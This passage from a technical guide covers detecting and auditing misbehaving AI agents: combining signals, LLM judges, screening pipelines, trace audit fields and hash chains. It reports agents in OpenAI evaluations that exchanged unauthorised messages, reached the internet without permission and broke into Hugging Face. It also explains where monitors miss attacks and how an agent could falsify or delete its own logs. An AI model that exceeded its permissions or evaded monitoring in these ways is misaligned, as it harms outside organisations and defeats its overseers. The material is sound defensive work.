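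AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Abbasi and colleagues used for comparison, avoids most of this exposure. Its language model receives the user's request and the agent's tool names and arguments, but not the tool responses, where the attacker plants the instruction. It judges whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The agent may still copy the attacker's words into its next tool call, so the model may still receive them. Without the tool responses, the model also cannot detect a false one.

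Model judges make many mistakes even when no attacker is trying to fool them. In Dubey's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It detected every agent that had drifted from its goal but only 18% of those working from corrupted content. In *Structural Baselines*, a Mistral model labelled 99% of runs as failures. Newer models may judge better than these two, but a company should measure its own judge on sessions with known outcomes before letting it close alerts.

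The company needs only a small part of the content to detect many attacks. The domains already suggested for the first-time rule reveal little about customers and leave little room for a planted instruction. If the company also recorded the file path or database name for tools that read confidential data, it would need the full text mainly to detect attacks that use a permitted destination.

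## Combining signals and deciding what to do

Once the company with the failed tests logs domains and file paths, it can look for three signals in each session: a call to a destination the agent has never contacted, three refused calls in a row, and a read of confidential data. None of these justifies an alert on its own. New destinations alone would give the fleet's analysts 1,000 rows a day. A session with all three signals is much rarer and may justify an alert.

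### Three weak signals in one session

The table uses invented rates for the fleet's 20,000 daily sessions, of which one session is harmful. The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful sessions that show the signal divided by the share of harmless sessions that show it.

| Signal | Harmless sessions with it | False alerts a day | Harmful sessions with it | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
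| New destination | 5% | 1,000 | 60% | 0.06% | 12 |
| Three refusals in a row | 2% | 400 | 50% | 0.12% | 25 |
| Confidential read | 10% | 2,000 | 80% | 0.04% | 8 |

If the signals are independent, all three occur together in 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.01% of harmless sessions, or two a day, and in 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24% of harmful sessions. A rule that requires all three therefore has a precision of 0.24 / 2.24, or about 11%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the same answer, because their product of 12 × 25 × 8 = 2,400 raises the odds of harm from 1:19,999 to about 1:8.

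Requiring all three signals produces two alerts a day, few enough for an analyst to check properly, but misses 76% of harmful sessions. Requiring any two would catch 70% of harmful sessions, but with 156 false alerts a day and a precision of 0.45%. The company could send sessions with all three signals to an analyst and those with only two to an automatic review.

### Which events to join

These figures depend on joining signals within a session. If the company instead joined them by agent over a whole day, about 172 of the 200 agents would show all three signals on an ordinary day. Each agent runs 100 sessions a day, so at the rates above it has a 99% chance of contacting at least one new destination, an 87% chance of at least one run of refusals, and a nearly 100% chance of reading confidential data.

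Joining signals only within sessions can miss attacks that an adversary spreads over many sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes 26 types of these attacks. A guardrail that judges each message separately misses them because no single message contains the attack.

The company can join events from different sessions if the events share something specific, such as a credential, a file or an outside address. If an agent saves a customer list to a temporary file on Monday and uploads that file on Thursday, the file path connects the two sessions. The agent's name would connect them too, but it would also connect them to the hundreds of other sessions the agent ran that week.

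### Sequences, scores and rules over other alerts

A sequence rule also checks the order of events. An agent must read data before sending it, so the company could alert only when the confidential read comes before the call to the new destination. If the two events occur in either order equally often in harmless sessions, this halves the false alerts to one a day without dropping any session in which the agent reads data and then sends it out.

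Also requiring the refusals to come first would be too strict, because an agent may be refused only when it tries to send the data. Elastic also considers rules on sequences easier to evade than its rules on single outcomes.

A risk score adds points for each signal and raises an alert when the total reaches a limit. If a signal's points are the base-2 logarithm of its likelihood ratio, each point doubles the odds of harm. The new destination adds 3.6 points, the refusals 4.6 and the confidential read 3.0, for a total of 11.2, but a session with starting odds of 1 to 19,999 would need 14.3 points to be as likely harmful as not.

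Vendors usually assign the scores in security products by judgement rather than calculating them this way, so two alerts with a score of 50 do not add up to certainty. Repetition also inflates scores. Four confidential reads at three points each would total 12, more than the total for one of each signal, even though the agent may only have opened a report in four parts. The company should count each signal once per session and check whether long sessions still dominate the top of the list.

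A higher-order rule looks for patterns in the alerts that other rules have produced. In January, Elastic (2026) published *Newly Observed Elastic Defend Behavior Alert*, which applies the first-time idea to alerts from its host security software. It groups five days of alerts by the rule that raised them and reports a rule only if its alerts meet four conditions:

- The earliest alert came within the past ten minutes.
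- All the alerts came from one host.
- There were at most ten.
- The earliest and latest alerts have the same timestamp.

The resulting alert has high severity and a risk score of 73. A rule that fires every day never qualifies, so analysts see the unusual alerts without reading the routine ones.

The last condition makes the limit of ten almost irrelevant. If an intruder triggers an unfamiliar rule twice, one second apart, before the query next runs, the timestamps differ and the query returns nothing. A company that copies the query should consider dropping that condition, and should replace `agent.id`, which here identifies Elastic's monitoring software on a host, with the ID of the AI agent.

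If the history covers less than a week, a rule that fires once a week looks new every time. An intruder who triggers only noisy rules will never appear in the results. For the company's three signals, the ordered rule is easier to test and explain than a score. A score becomes more useful when there are a dozen signals and too many combinations to write out.

### When signals share a cause

The estimate of two false alerts a day assumed that the signals occur independently in harmless sessions, but they probably don't. Giving an agent a new job is harmless but produces all three signals, because the agent contacts new destinations, runs into permissions that nobody has updated, and reads data it did not need before.

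Suppose 200 of the daily sessions are new jobs of this kind, and 80% of them contact a new destination, 50% have three refusals in a row and 50% read confidential data. Even if the signals are independent within this group, 200 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 40 sessions have all three. If the overall rates are the same as in the first table, the remaining sessions add about one more. The company then gets 41 false alerts a day instead of two, and precision falls from 11% to 0.6%.

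The correct calculation measures each signal among sessions that already have the earlier ones. For two signals, A and B, the combined likelihood ratio is

P(A | harmful) / P(A | harmless) × P(B | A, harmful) / P(B | A, harmless)

Three refusals in a row occur in 2% of all harmless sessions, but in 9.3% of harmless sessions that also contact a new destination. If the signals are independent in harmful sessions, the likelihood ratio for refusals is 0.5 / 0.093 = 5.4 instead of 25. Among harmless sessions with both signals, 44% also read confidential data, so the ratio for that signal falls to 0.8 / 0.44 = 1.8.

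| Signal | Ratio on its own | Ratio after the signals above it |
|---|---|---|
| New destination | 12 | 12 |
| Three refusals in a row | 25 | 5.4 |
| Confidential read | 8 | 1.8 |
| Product | 2,400 | about 116 |

Multiplying the separate ratios overstates the evidence by a factor of about 20. A risk score that adds the logarithms of the ratios has the same problem, because that is equivalent to multiplying them.

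The company can check this before switching the rule on by counting the stored sessions that contain all three signals. If the signals were independent, there would be about 28 such sessions in two weeks, so a count of nearly 600 would mean that they share a cause. Connecting the rule to a record of new assignments would remove many of these alerts, though an analyst should still check that the agent's actions fit the new job.

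Sometimes one signal adds nothing to detection because another already catches the same attacks. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examined a score based on an agent's sequence of actions. In its test data, harmless agents emailed only colleagues, so a check for outside recipients separated the attacks on its own. The score could still rank alerts or give a warning before the email went out. At a company that legitimately emails customers, the recipient check would flag every outside message, so a second signal would be more valuable.

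Some systems treat signals as independent for convenience. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system that looks for compromised business accounts using rules and a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies probabilities as if each piece of evidence were independent. The system runs a separate guard against false positives before any enforcement. This type of classifier can rank accounts well even when its probabilities are wrong, so its output may be good enough to choose which account to review next but not to justify closing one.

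### Screening every session and reviewing a few

The system for business accounts also has a language-model agent that gathers evidence. Its reviews take 175 seconds on average, compared with 21 milliseconds for the rules and the classifier together. Reviewing all of the fleet's 20,000 daily sessions would take 972 hours, or about 40 copies of the agent running around the clock. Reviewing 1% of them would take less than ten hours.

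Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview in September 2026, screens all the traffic with statistical checks and small machine-learning models, then uses a language model to review the outliers. The catalogue-scraping session described earlier went through both steps. Google Cloud lists a third layer, which examines individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

The language model needs the text of prompts and responses, so a company has to turn on the setting that captures them, which raises the privacy problems already described. Its agents must also run on Google's platform and use Google's development kit for Python. Agents that don't qualify don't appear in the list of monitored agents, so a company could see no findings and wrongly conclude that its whole fleet is behaving well.

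The analysis runs outside the agent's live work. According to Help Net Security, an application can fetch the findings and use their severity and probability to block later tool calls or stop a later turn. This could interrupt a long scrape of a catalogue, but it couldn't stop a single harmful email, because the agent would already have sent it.

Snowflake's Dangerous Agent Activity Detection system looks for both misuse by people and agents that exceed their task. A small language model first screens sessions and discards those it judges harmless. A more capable model then assesses the rest with extra context, such as the person's role and what they have permission to test. Each model returns a decision, evidence, a short explanation and a confidence score.

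Snowflake tested the system on about 6,000 sessions from staff who simulate attacks. Screening found potentially risky activity for every participant, but the system issued no alerts after considering their authorisation. This is a good result for reducing false positives. It does not show that the system would have raised an alert if a participant had exceeded their authorisation.

In another trial, the system flagged three people across about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff. In one case, an agent had shut down a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two cases were ordinary development work that looked like network mapping. Three flagged people are too few to estimate precision.

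Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 sessions a day and reports that it flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36 a day. Snowflake does not report how many of the flagged sessions turn out to be harmful, so the figure indicates how many sessions there are to review but not how accurate the flags are.

In *ADR* (2026), analysts reviewed sessions passed to them by a tiered detector in use at a company, and rated 34% as true positives, 17% as correct but not malicious, and 49% as false positives. The most common true positive was an exposed credential, which happens fairly often in real use, while most other kinds of attack are very rare. Many of the false positives came from long sessions in which an agent analysed a large codebase.

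### What screening hides from the reviewer

A reviewer cannot find harm in a session that the screen has discarded. The share of harmful sessions found is

share the screen passes on × share of those that the reviewer recognises

If the screen sends 70% of harmful sessions to the reviewer, and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, the system finds 63% of harmful sessions. A perfect reviewer would raise that only to 70%. A screen based on call volume and repetition would probably discard a session in which the 03:12 agent reads one customer file and sends one email, even if the harm would be obvious to someone who read the text.

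The company should test the reviewer on sessions that its own screen has passed on, because those sessions look odd and the reviewer may wrongly flag more of them. Suppose the screen passes on 1% of harmless sessions, or 200 a day, and the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of ordinary harmless sessions but 40% of odd-looking ones. The analyst would then get 80 false alerts a day, rather than the ten expected from the 5% rate.

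Measuring what the screen misses is harder. The company could send the reviewer a random 1% of the discarded sessions, but if the screen misses 0.3 harmful sessions a day, the sample would include one about every 11 months. Planting harmful test sessions gives an estimate sooner. If the screen sends the reviewer 70 of 100 varied test sessions, it probably catches between 60% and 80% of similar attacks.

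Snowflake had three models independently review every session in its evaluation, including those the system had judged harmless, and sent disagreements to people. This can find cases that the system missed, but Snowflake does not report how many the reviews found. The method depends on the models making different mistakes. If each model misses 20% of harmful sessions, all three miss only 0.8% when their errors are independent, but could miss the full 20% when they make the same errors. No person would see those missed sessions, because the models agreed.

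Severity labels can also filter out alerts when analysts have no time for the lowest-severity ones. Databricks has 17 specialised agents that triage every low-severity alert, and claims a true-positive rate ten times that of its high- and medium-severity escalations. If that figure is right, its severity labels were a poor guide to which alerts people should read.

A reviewer that searches for more evidence may find none because sampling has dropped a trace or the log omits tool arguments. A model may take the empty result as a sign that nothing happened. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) distinguishes an empty result from evidence of harmless activity. In its design, one component collects and records the evidence, a second proposes a verdict, and a third challenges it. The researchers separated these roles after finding that a model's verdicts got worse overall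 when it reviewed its own reasoning in the same context.

### From a verdict to a response

After a review, the company has to decide what to do with the agent. Intezer (2026), which sells automated triage, separates the verdict on how dangerous an activity looks from the decision about how to respond. Its platform judged 79.8% of AI-related alerts harmless and closed 81.7% without showing them to anyone, so it closed at least 1.9% without a harmless verdict. It escalated only 5.4% to a person and flagged the rest for follow-up. These figures show how much work the platform removed, but not how many of the closed alerts were dangerous.

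An uncertain verdict can still justify a quick response if the response is cheap and reversible. Suppose pausing a harmless session costs the company $50 in delayed work, while failing to pause a harmful one costs $5,000. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds

50 / (50 + 5,000) ≈ 1%

This assumes that a pause prevents the whole loss. At a precision of 11%, the company should pause every session that triggers the three-signal rule. But if new jobs cause most of the alerts, precision is only 0.6%, so pausing would cost more than it saved and someone should check the session first. Treating the signals as independent would therefore lead the company to pause sessions that it should check first.

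Stopping an agent halfway through a payment run could cost far more than $50, so the company should set the limit separately for each kind of work. The system for business accounts acts automatically in most cases but keeps a human reviewer for some managed accounts, where a wrong decision would do the most damage.

The analyst's answer can also change future alerts. In Entra ID Protection, Microsoft offers two ways to clear an agent that turns out to be harmless:

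| Choice | When to use it | Effect on similar activity |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm safe | the alert was a false positive | the system avoids flagging it |
| Dismiss risk | the risk no longer applies, or the alert was correct but the activity was harmless | the system keeps flagging it |

Suppose a security tester has an agent try several forbidden resources, and Entra flags the failed attempts. Although the test was safe, choosing "Confirm safe" would train Entra to ignore similar activity, including the same pattern from an intruder. "Dismiss risk" closes the case without that training. Microsoft does not specify how similar the activity must be, so an analyst cannot tell in advance how much "Confirm safe" will suppress.

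An analyst can also confirm that the agent has been compromised, which sets its risk to high and blocks its access if the company has a policy to do so. Alternatively, the analyst can disable the agent's sign-ins altogether. Elastic's rule for newly observed alerts offers no such choices, and an alert becomes part of the five-day history whatever an analyst concluded about it.

In a two-stage system, analysts give feedback only on the sessions they receive. If they keep marking a kind of session as safe and the screen learns to discard it, nobody will see later examples or correct the screen when it wrongly discards them. The company should keep sending the reviewer a few discarded sessions of each common kind. This will seldom catch an attack, but it will show when the sessions have changed.

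### OpenAI's alerts before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face tested both the detection of signals and people's decisions about them. In its incident report, OpenAI lists several points at which staff had an alert or other information about the agents involved. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Alert or discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | a port sweep inside the research environment | responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
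| 5 July | an alert after an internal service failed | responders found an administrator-level compromise, took the service offline and added restrictions; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | unusual identity-related API calls | responders began stopping evaluation runs at 17:37 |
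| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | the two companies compared evidence and found a probable link |

The port-sweep alert was correct, and so was the finding that an evaluation had caused it, but the response was a mistake. A cyber evaluation allows agents to attack a test target, so some scanning is normal, but that permission does not extend to the company's own network. OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff advised against stopping the run. They may have seen many harmless alerts from similar evaluations, but the report gives no count of those.

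Different people held the other evidence. An internal team had noticed unauthorised messages between agents and unauthorised internet access in May, and the responders on 27 June also found the messages. Yet OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. A rule that grouped alerts by evaluation might have shown the same person both the port sweep and the compromised service, but it could not have included the May observation unless someone had recorded it in the same system.

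The 19 July alert started the investigation that found the link, but it offers little support for any particular type of rule. OpenAI says only that its security monitoring tool identified unusual calls, so the trigger could have been the number of calls, the first use of a tool, a known attack pattern or a statistical model. Nothing at the time connected the alert to Hugging Face.

Shared credentials connected the two investigations. When OpenAI's responders contacted Hugging Face about the credentials they had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents stored files. These matches were much stronger evidence of a connection than both companies detecting unusual activity in the same month.

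### Hugging Face's correlated signals

Hugging Face detected the compromise by correlating signals from a pipeline in which language models triage security telemetry, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure does not state when the pipeline flagged the compromise or how many false alarms it raised.

Later accounts are less favourable. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, which draws on the technical report that Hugging Face published on 27 July, says that the correlation engine detected the attack but failed to get people's attention. Security controls had blocked many attempts over several days, but nobody followed up. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* interprets the same report differently, saying that several systems produced signals, but their severity was not raised and nobody connected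 them in time. In both accounts, the signals existed well before there was an effective response.

Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend coverage matters because about two-thirds of the agents' actions in the attack (11,569) took place on Saturday and Sunday, according to noze's daily figures. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came at weekends.

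Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* replays 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying that it reconstructed these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox the agent had used. A detection rule running during the attack would not necessarily have had nearly as full a record.

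Hugging Face used language models for most of the reconstruction. It says they built the timeline, identified the credentials the agents had touched and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused the work because the logs contained attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own servers. A company that relies on a model to review alerts should check in advance that the model will process logs containing such commands.

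Elastic later recreated the intrusion from public reports and mock data and ran it through its own correlation product, which assembled the alerts into an attack chain. Elastic wrote the mock data after the attack was known, so the exercise shows what the product outputs but not whether it would have found the attack among a week of ordinary alerts.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The monitors examine this reasoning together with tool calls, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

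Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the run unless staff can rule out a problem, whereas on 27 June the run continued unless staff found a reason to stop it. If the alert at 12:03 on 19 July had come under this rule and paged the teams at once, they would have had until 12:33 to rule out a problem, about five hours before responders began stopping the runs.

The rule might not have changed the decision in June. The port-sweep alert came from a security tool, not a chain-of-thought monitor, and OpenAI is still developing the triggers that determine which security signals require escalation. Responders could also have taken the fact that a cyber evaluation caused the alert as proof of a false positive. The rule works only if responders have to establish both where the activity came from and that the evaluation permitted it.

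The pause also depends on someone answering the page. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody does, and on tools to stop every run of a given evaluation at once. Until these work, an evaluation will keep running if nobody sees the page, for example on a Sunday.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Its report doesn't include a replay of the incident to support this, or a false-positive rate. OpenAI also improved its detection of this behaviour after studying the incident, so even a successful replay would test the monitors on a case their designers already knew.

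The report has slightly better evidence for a different safeguard, in which a model reviews each tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, this review would have caught most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI does not report how often it would have interrupted harmless work.

Even if the claim about paging is right, an earlier alert may not have been enough. The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the agents first broke into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Staff investigated it, found that the evaluation had caused it and let the evaluation continue.

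## Auditing an autonomous workflow from its traces

An analyst has minutes to decide whether to pause an agent, while an auditor usually reviews the session months later, when somebody disputes what happened. The auditor wants to know what the agent did, who authorized it, which limits applied, and whether the record is complete and unaltered.

### Five questions for one trace

Suppose Dana, who works in accounts at the company with the failed tests, asks an agent called pay-run to pay a supplier's invoice for €4,800. Pay-run has a second agent, supplier-check, look up the supplier, then sends the payment. The company requires a person's approval for any payment above €1,000. Three months later, it turns out that the bank account on the invoice belonged to a fraudster. The auditor has this trace:

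```
invoke_agent pay-run (version 2.3)               10:00:00
├── chat example-model                           10:00:00
├── invoke_agent supplier-check (version 1.1)    10:00:06
│   ├── chat example-model                       10:00:06
│   ├── execute_tool lookup_supplier             10:00:11
│   └── chat example-model                       10:00:12
├── chat example-model                           10:00:17
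└── execute_tool send_payment                    10:00:23
```

| Question | In the trace | Missing from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | the agents, models and tools that ran, with times | the amount and the bank account, unless the company logs arguments |
| On whose authority? | the names and versions of both agents | Dana's name, and whether the payment used her credential or pay-run's own |
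| Under which limits? | nothing by default | the €1,000 rule and any approval |
| Is the record complete? | every span that has a parent is linked to it | any call that no software recorded |
| Has anyone altered it? | nothing | evidence either way |

If the trace recorded the tool's arguments, the auditor could read the payment amount and account number. But the last span would still show only that the tool returned without an error, and the bank might have rejected the payment an hour later. The recorded model supplier may also be wrong, because OpenTelemetry asks software to fill in that field to the best of its knowledge and warns that the actual supplier may differ.

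Two optional fields give partial information about limits. One lists the tools available to the model, so it would show that pay-run could send payments but not the maximum amount. The other holds the model's instructions, which might include "ask a person before paying more than €1,000". But a model can fail to follow an instruction, so the auditor would still need to know whether any software enforced the rule.

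### Who delegated the task

OpenTelemetry lists 50 current attributes for generative AI. Four describe the agent (its name, ID, version and description), but none identifies the person who delegated the task, the approval that applied or the policy that permitted a call. The span for creating an agent can record the new agent's name, model and instructions, but it also has no field for the person who ordered its creation.

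The list includes fields for evaluation results, with labels such as "pass". These fields record judgements about an output's quality, but an auditor could mistake them for approvals. TinyFish notes that the conventions define no attribute for a human approval and no way to link an approval to the action it authorised.

Later versions don't seem to have changed this. OpenTelemetry's list already includes the invoke_workflow operation from version 1.41 but still has no field for a delegator or an approval. According to Wang, the conventions' new repository had no official release by late August. Kovrr's *OpenTelemetry and AI Governance* (2026), published that month, also finds that a span does not show whether the agent used its own credential or a delegated one.

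Kovrr describes the gap as deliberate. A standard verdict on whether an action was acceptable would need a standard policy, and companies' policies differ. That is a good reason to leave out verdicts, but it doesn't explain why the delegator is missing, since Dana's name is as much a plain fact as the agent's version number. (Kovrr sells software that connects traces to identities and policies, so the gap is good for its business.)

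### Fields that would fill the gap

Until the conventions change, the company can add its own attributes to the send_payment span. These names and values are invented:

| Added field | Value | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| example.delegated_by | dana | who asked for the payment |
| example.credential_owner | pay-run | whose permissions the payment tool checked |
| example.policy_version | payments-7 | which limits applied that day |
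| example.policy_result | allow | what the check decided |
| example.approval_id | 5512 | which approval to look up |

The approval itself should be recorded in the system where the person gave it, with the exact amount and account number. Otherwise, an agent could obtain approval to pay €4,800 to one account and cite it for a payment to another. In this case, the approval record would also show whether Dana saw the fraudster's account number before she agreed.

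Some projects have already defined such fields. Microsoft's telemetry format includes the calling agent's ID, name and user account, and requires them when one agent calls another. These fields would identify pay-run as the caller of supplier-check even if the link between the spans broke. But the account may belong to the agent itself, so it might not identify Dana.

Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project, proposes passing the delegating user's ID between programs along with the trace. It also records the action taken after a policy check (allow or deny) separately from the outcome of the check (success, failure or unknown). If a check crashed and the software let a payment through anyway, the record could show "allow" with "failure", which an auditor would want to investigate. The proposal gives each rule its own span, so the auditor could also see which rule refused a call. Claude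 Code's log lacks this detail.

A user ID that travels as plain text is only a claim, because any program on the way can change it. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose keeping the chain of delegation in the signed credential that authorises a call, with a simpler copy for tracing. Their design has four types of record, which for Dana's payment could contain the following:

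| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Dana asks pay-run to pay the invoice |
| Delegation | pay-run lets supplier-check read supplier records until 10:30 |
| Authorisation transition | Dana's approval adds permission to pay €4,800 |
| Action | the payment tool receives a request for €4,800 from pay-run, on behalf of Dana |

Each record contains the trace ID and points to an earlier event. An auditor can work out what an agent had permission to do at any moment by replaying the authorisation transitions in order.

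The draft's sample records, which all share a trace ID, show how this could expose a problem, though probably by accident. An agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, but the user does not approve writing to the calendar until 10:02. The agent also gives a sub-agent permission to send email, although no record shows that the agent had that permission itself. The samples are only meant to illustrate the format, and a real agent might hold a second credential. But if these records came from a real run, the auditor would have to find out whether the agent had acted without permission or a record was wrong.

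Such records matter most when several companies are involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's agent contacted a booking agency's agent, which contacted an airline's. If each agent had recorded the request it received and the request it passed on, the user could find out which one dropped the request for a cheap fare and whom to ask for a refund.

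None of this is a standard. Two individuals wrote the draft, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has not endorsed it. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF in May for a meeting to prepare a working group, and the IETF declined the request on 6 July. Another individual draft, by Sato, proposes governance attributes for OpenTelemetry.

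### Debugging traces and audit records

Even with the added fields, a trace collected for debugging may be a poor audit record. A developer who loses one trace in ten can usually find the same fault in the other nine, but the auditor needs the trace of this particular payment.

| | Debugging trace | Audit record |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | a share of runs is often enough | every action that matters |
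| Failed delivery | the software may drop spans, and the agent carries on | the software retries, or refuses the action |
| Retention | often days or weeks | months or years, set by law or policy |
| Access | developers, some of whom can delete data | few readers, and nobody who can edit |
| Content | none by default, or whole prompts | who acted, on what, with which permission and result |

The rule on failed delivery is the hardest to accept. OpenBao, a program for storing passwords and keys, denies a request if none of its audit outputs can record it. GitLab, which uses OpenBao, recognises that relying only on network streaming is therefore risky, because requests could be blocked. If the invented fleet applied the same rule to every tool call, a one-hour fault in the audit store would stop 192,000 / 24 = 8,000 calls. The company could apply the rule only to payments, deletions and permission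 changes, and let other calls continue while their records queue on disk.

A complete record of short entries needs little storage. At 245 characters per entry, six months of the fleet's tool calls would take about 9 gigabytes.

### Fifteen missing calls

The auditor can test whether the traces are complete by comparing them with another record of the same activity. If the company's gateway logged 1,000 tool calls in a day and the traces for the same agents and hours contain 985, at least 15 calls need an explanation.

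The auditor should match individual calls, for example by request number, because comparing totals can miss calls that are absent from either record. Suppose the gateway recorded 1,000 calls and the traces recorded 985. If only 980 calls match, the traces lack 20 calls that the gateway recorded, and the gateway lacks five that the traces recorded. Calls could be missing from both records even if each total were 1,000.

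Suppose all 985 do match. The auditor then looks into the other 15:

| Calls | Explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | the spans arrived after the auditor ran the query | run it again later |
| 4 | one agent's software writes no tool spans | fix the software and use the gateway's log for this period |
| 3 | the gateway retried a call and logged it twice | count each call once |
| 1 | no agent was running with that credential | treat it as a possible theft |

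The first three causes are ordinary and explain 14 of the 15 calls. The remaining call may be the most important of the day, and a company that accepted 98.5% coverage as good enough would have missed it.

The types of calls that are missing can also indicate why they are missing. If 50 of the 1,000 calls were payments and the traces lost calls at random, we would expect fewer than one payment among the 15 missing calls. Ten missing payments would suggest that a fault affects the payment tool in particular, or that somebody has been deleting records.

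Neither record includes a call that both missed. If the two systems lose calls independently, the auditor can estimate how many there are. With 980 matched calls, 20 only in the gateway's log and five only in the traces, the estimate is

20 × 5 / 980 ≈ 0.1 calls.

This is reassuring about accidental losses but not deliberate ones. An intruder who ran commands in the agent's shell with its telemetry turned off would bypass both records, so the losses would not be independent. To find those commands, the auditor would need a third source, such as the host's record of programs run. The auditor cannot cross-check calls that the agent's own settings refuse, because only the agent's telemetry shows them.

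### What a hash chain can prove

A complete record is little use if somebody changed it afterwards. One common protection is a hash chain, which works because even a small change to a record gives it a completely different hash. Each record in the chain stores the hash of the record before it, along with its own hash, which covers both its contents and that earlier hash:

hash of record n = H(contents of record n, hash of record n − 1)

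H is the hash function, such as SHA-256. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana asks pay-run to pay the invoice | 0000 | 7a3f |
| 2 | supplier-check finds the supplier | 7a3f | c190 |
| 3 | pay-run sends €4,800 | c190 | 52be |

If someone changes record 2, its contents no longer produce c190. Replacing c190 with the correct new hash would repair record 2 but break the link from record 3. Deleting record 2 would also break that link.

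But someone who can rewrite the whole file can change record 2 and recalculate every hash after it, which takes seconds even for a long chain. They can also delete record 3, since a chain that ends early is still valid. The company therefore has to regularly copy the latest hash and the record count to a place that person cannot change. If it does this every hour, any change to older records will create a mismatch, but up to an hour of recent records remains exposed.

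The copy can go to a transparency log, a separate service that only adds entries and issues a receipt for each. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that once the service has issued a receipt, nobody can deny that the record existed with that content. They recommend registering records with more than one service if an auditor needs protection against a dishonest one.

A hash chain cannot prove that its entries were true when logged or that every event was logged. If pay-run's software records €480 when the payment was €4,800, the chain preserves the false amount. If the software never records the payment, the chain has two valid records and no gap. The auditor can detect these errors only by comparing the chain with another source, such as the bank's statement.

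The chain also fixes the order in which records arrived, which may differ from the order of events. For example, the span for a long shell command could arrive after the record of a payment that followed the command. The records should therefore also keep their original times.

With 200 agents writing at once, it may be easier to keep one chain per session than a single chain for the whole fleet. But then somebody could delete a whole session without breaking any other chain. To detect this, the company could add the first and last hash of every session to a central chain, which would show that a session had started even if its own records later disappeared.

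### Keeping records outside the agent's reach

A manipulated agent with access to its own log could delete the payment record and rebuild the chain. Agents often have shell access, so they can edit any file their account can. Kühlewind and Birkholz separate the audit store from the agent because, they argue, an agent's record of itself may be useful telemetry but cannot settle a dispute with an outsider.

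The company can give the agent's software a credential that lets it add records but not read, change or delete them. A separate team should control the store. Apeiro's *Observability*, part of the documentation for an EU-funded cloud design, recommends storage that lets data be written once and read many times. Hugging Face rebuilt most of the July intrusion from the agent's own logs, but a company cannot count on an intruder leaving such logs behind.

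Separation protects a record only after it leaves the agent's process. A manipulated agent can still send false records or none at all, so the tool that carries out an action should record it too. In Dana's case, the payment tool would log the request it received, whatever pay-run reported. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the components collude to falsify the records.

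### OpenTelemetry's work on audit logs

OpenTelemetry can already carry audit records as ordinary logs, but according to Apeiro it lacks agreed names for audit events and does not guarantee delivery. Apeiro's teams say they are working with the OpenTelemetry community on a convention for audit logs and on extensions to the software that produces telemetry and the collector that forwards it.

This work appears to be at an early stage. ApeiroRA's *Audit Log Proof of Concept for OpenTelemetry* is a small demonstration meant to clarify the requirements and show possible solutions. It refers to a proposal submitted to the OpenTelemetry community, but neither is an adopted specification. A company that needs audit records now should define its own format and test what happens to the records when the network or the collector fails. If OpenTelemetry later adopts a convention, the company can translate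 its records.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The classification depends on what the agent is used for. An agent that screens job applications would generally be high-risk, while the 03:12 agent, which investigates failed software tests, would not.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to these purposes:

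- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and markets it, to monitor it after release
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to monitor its operation

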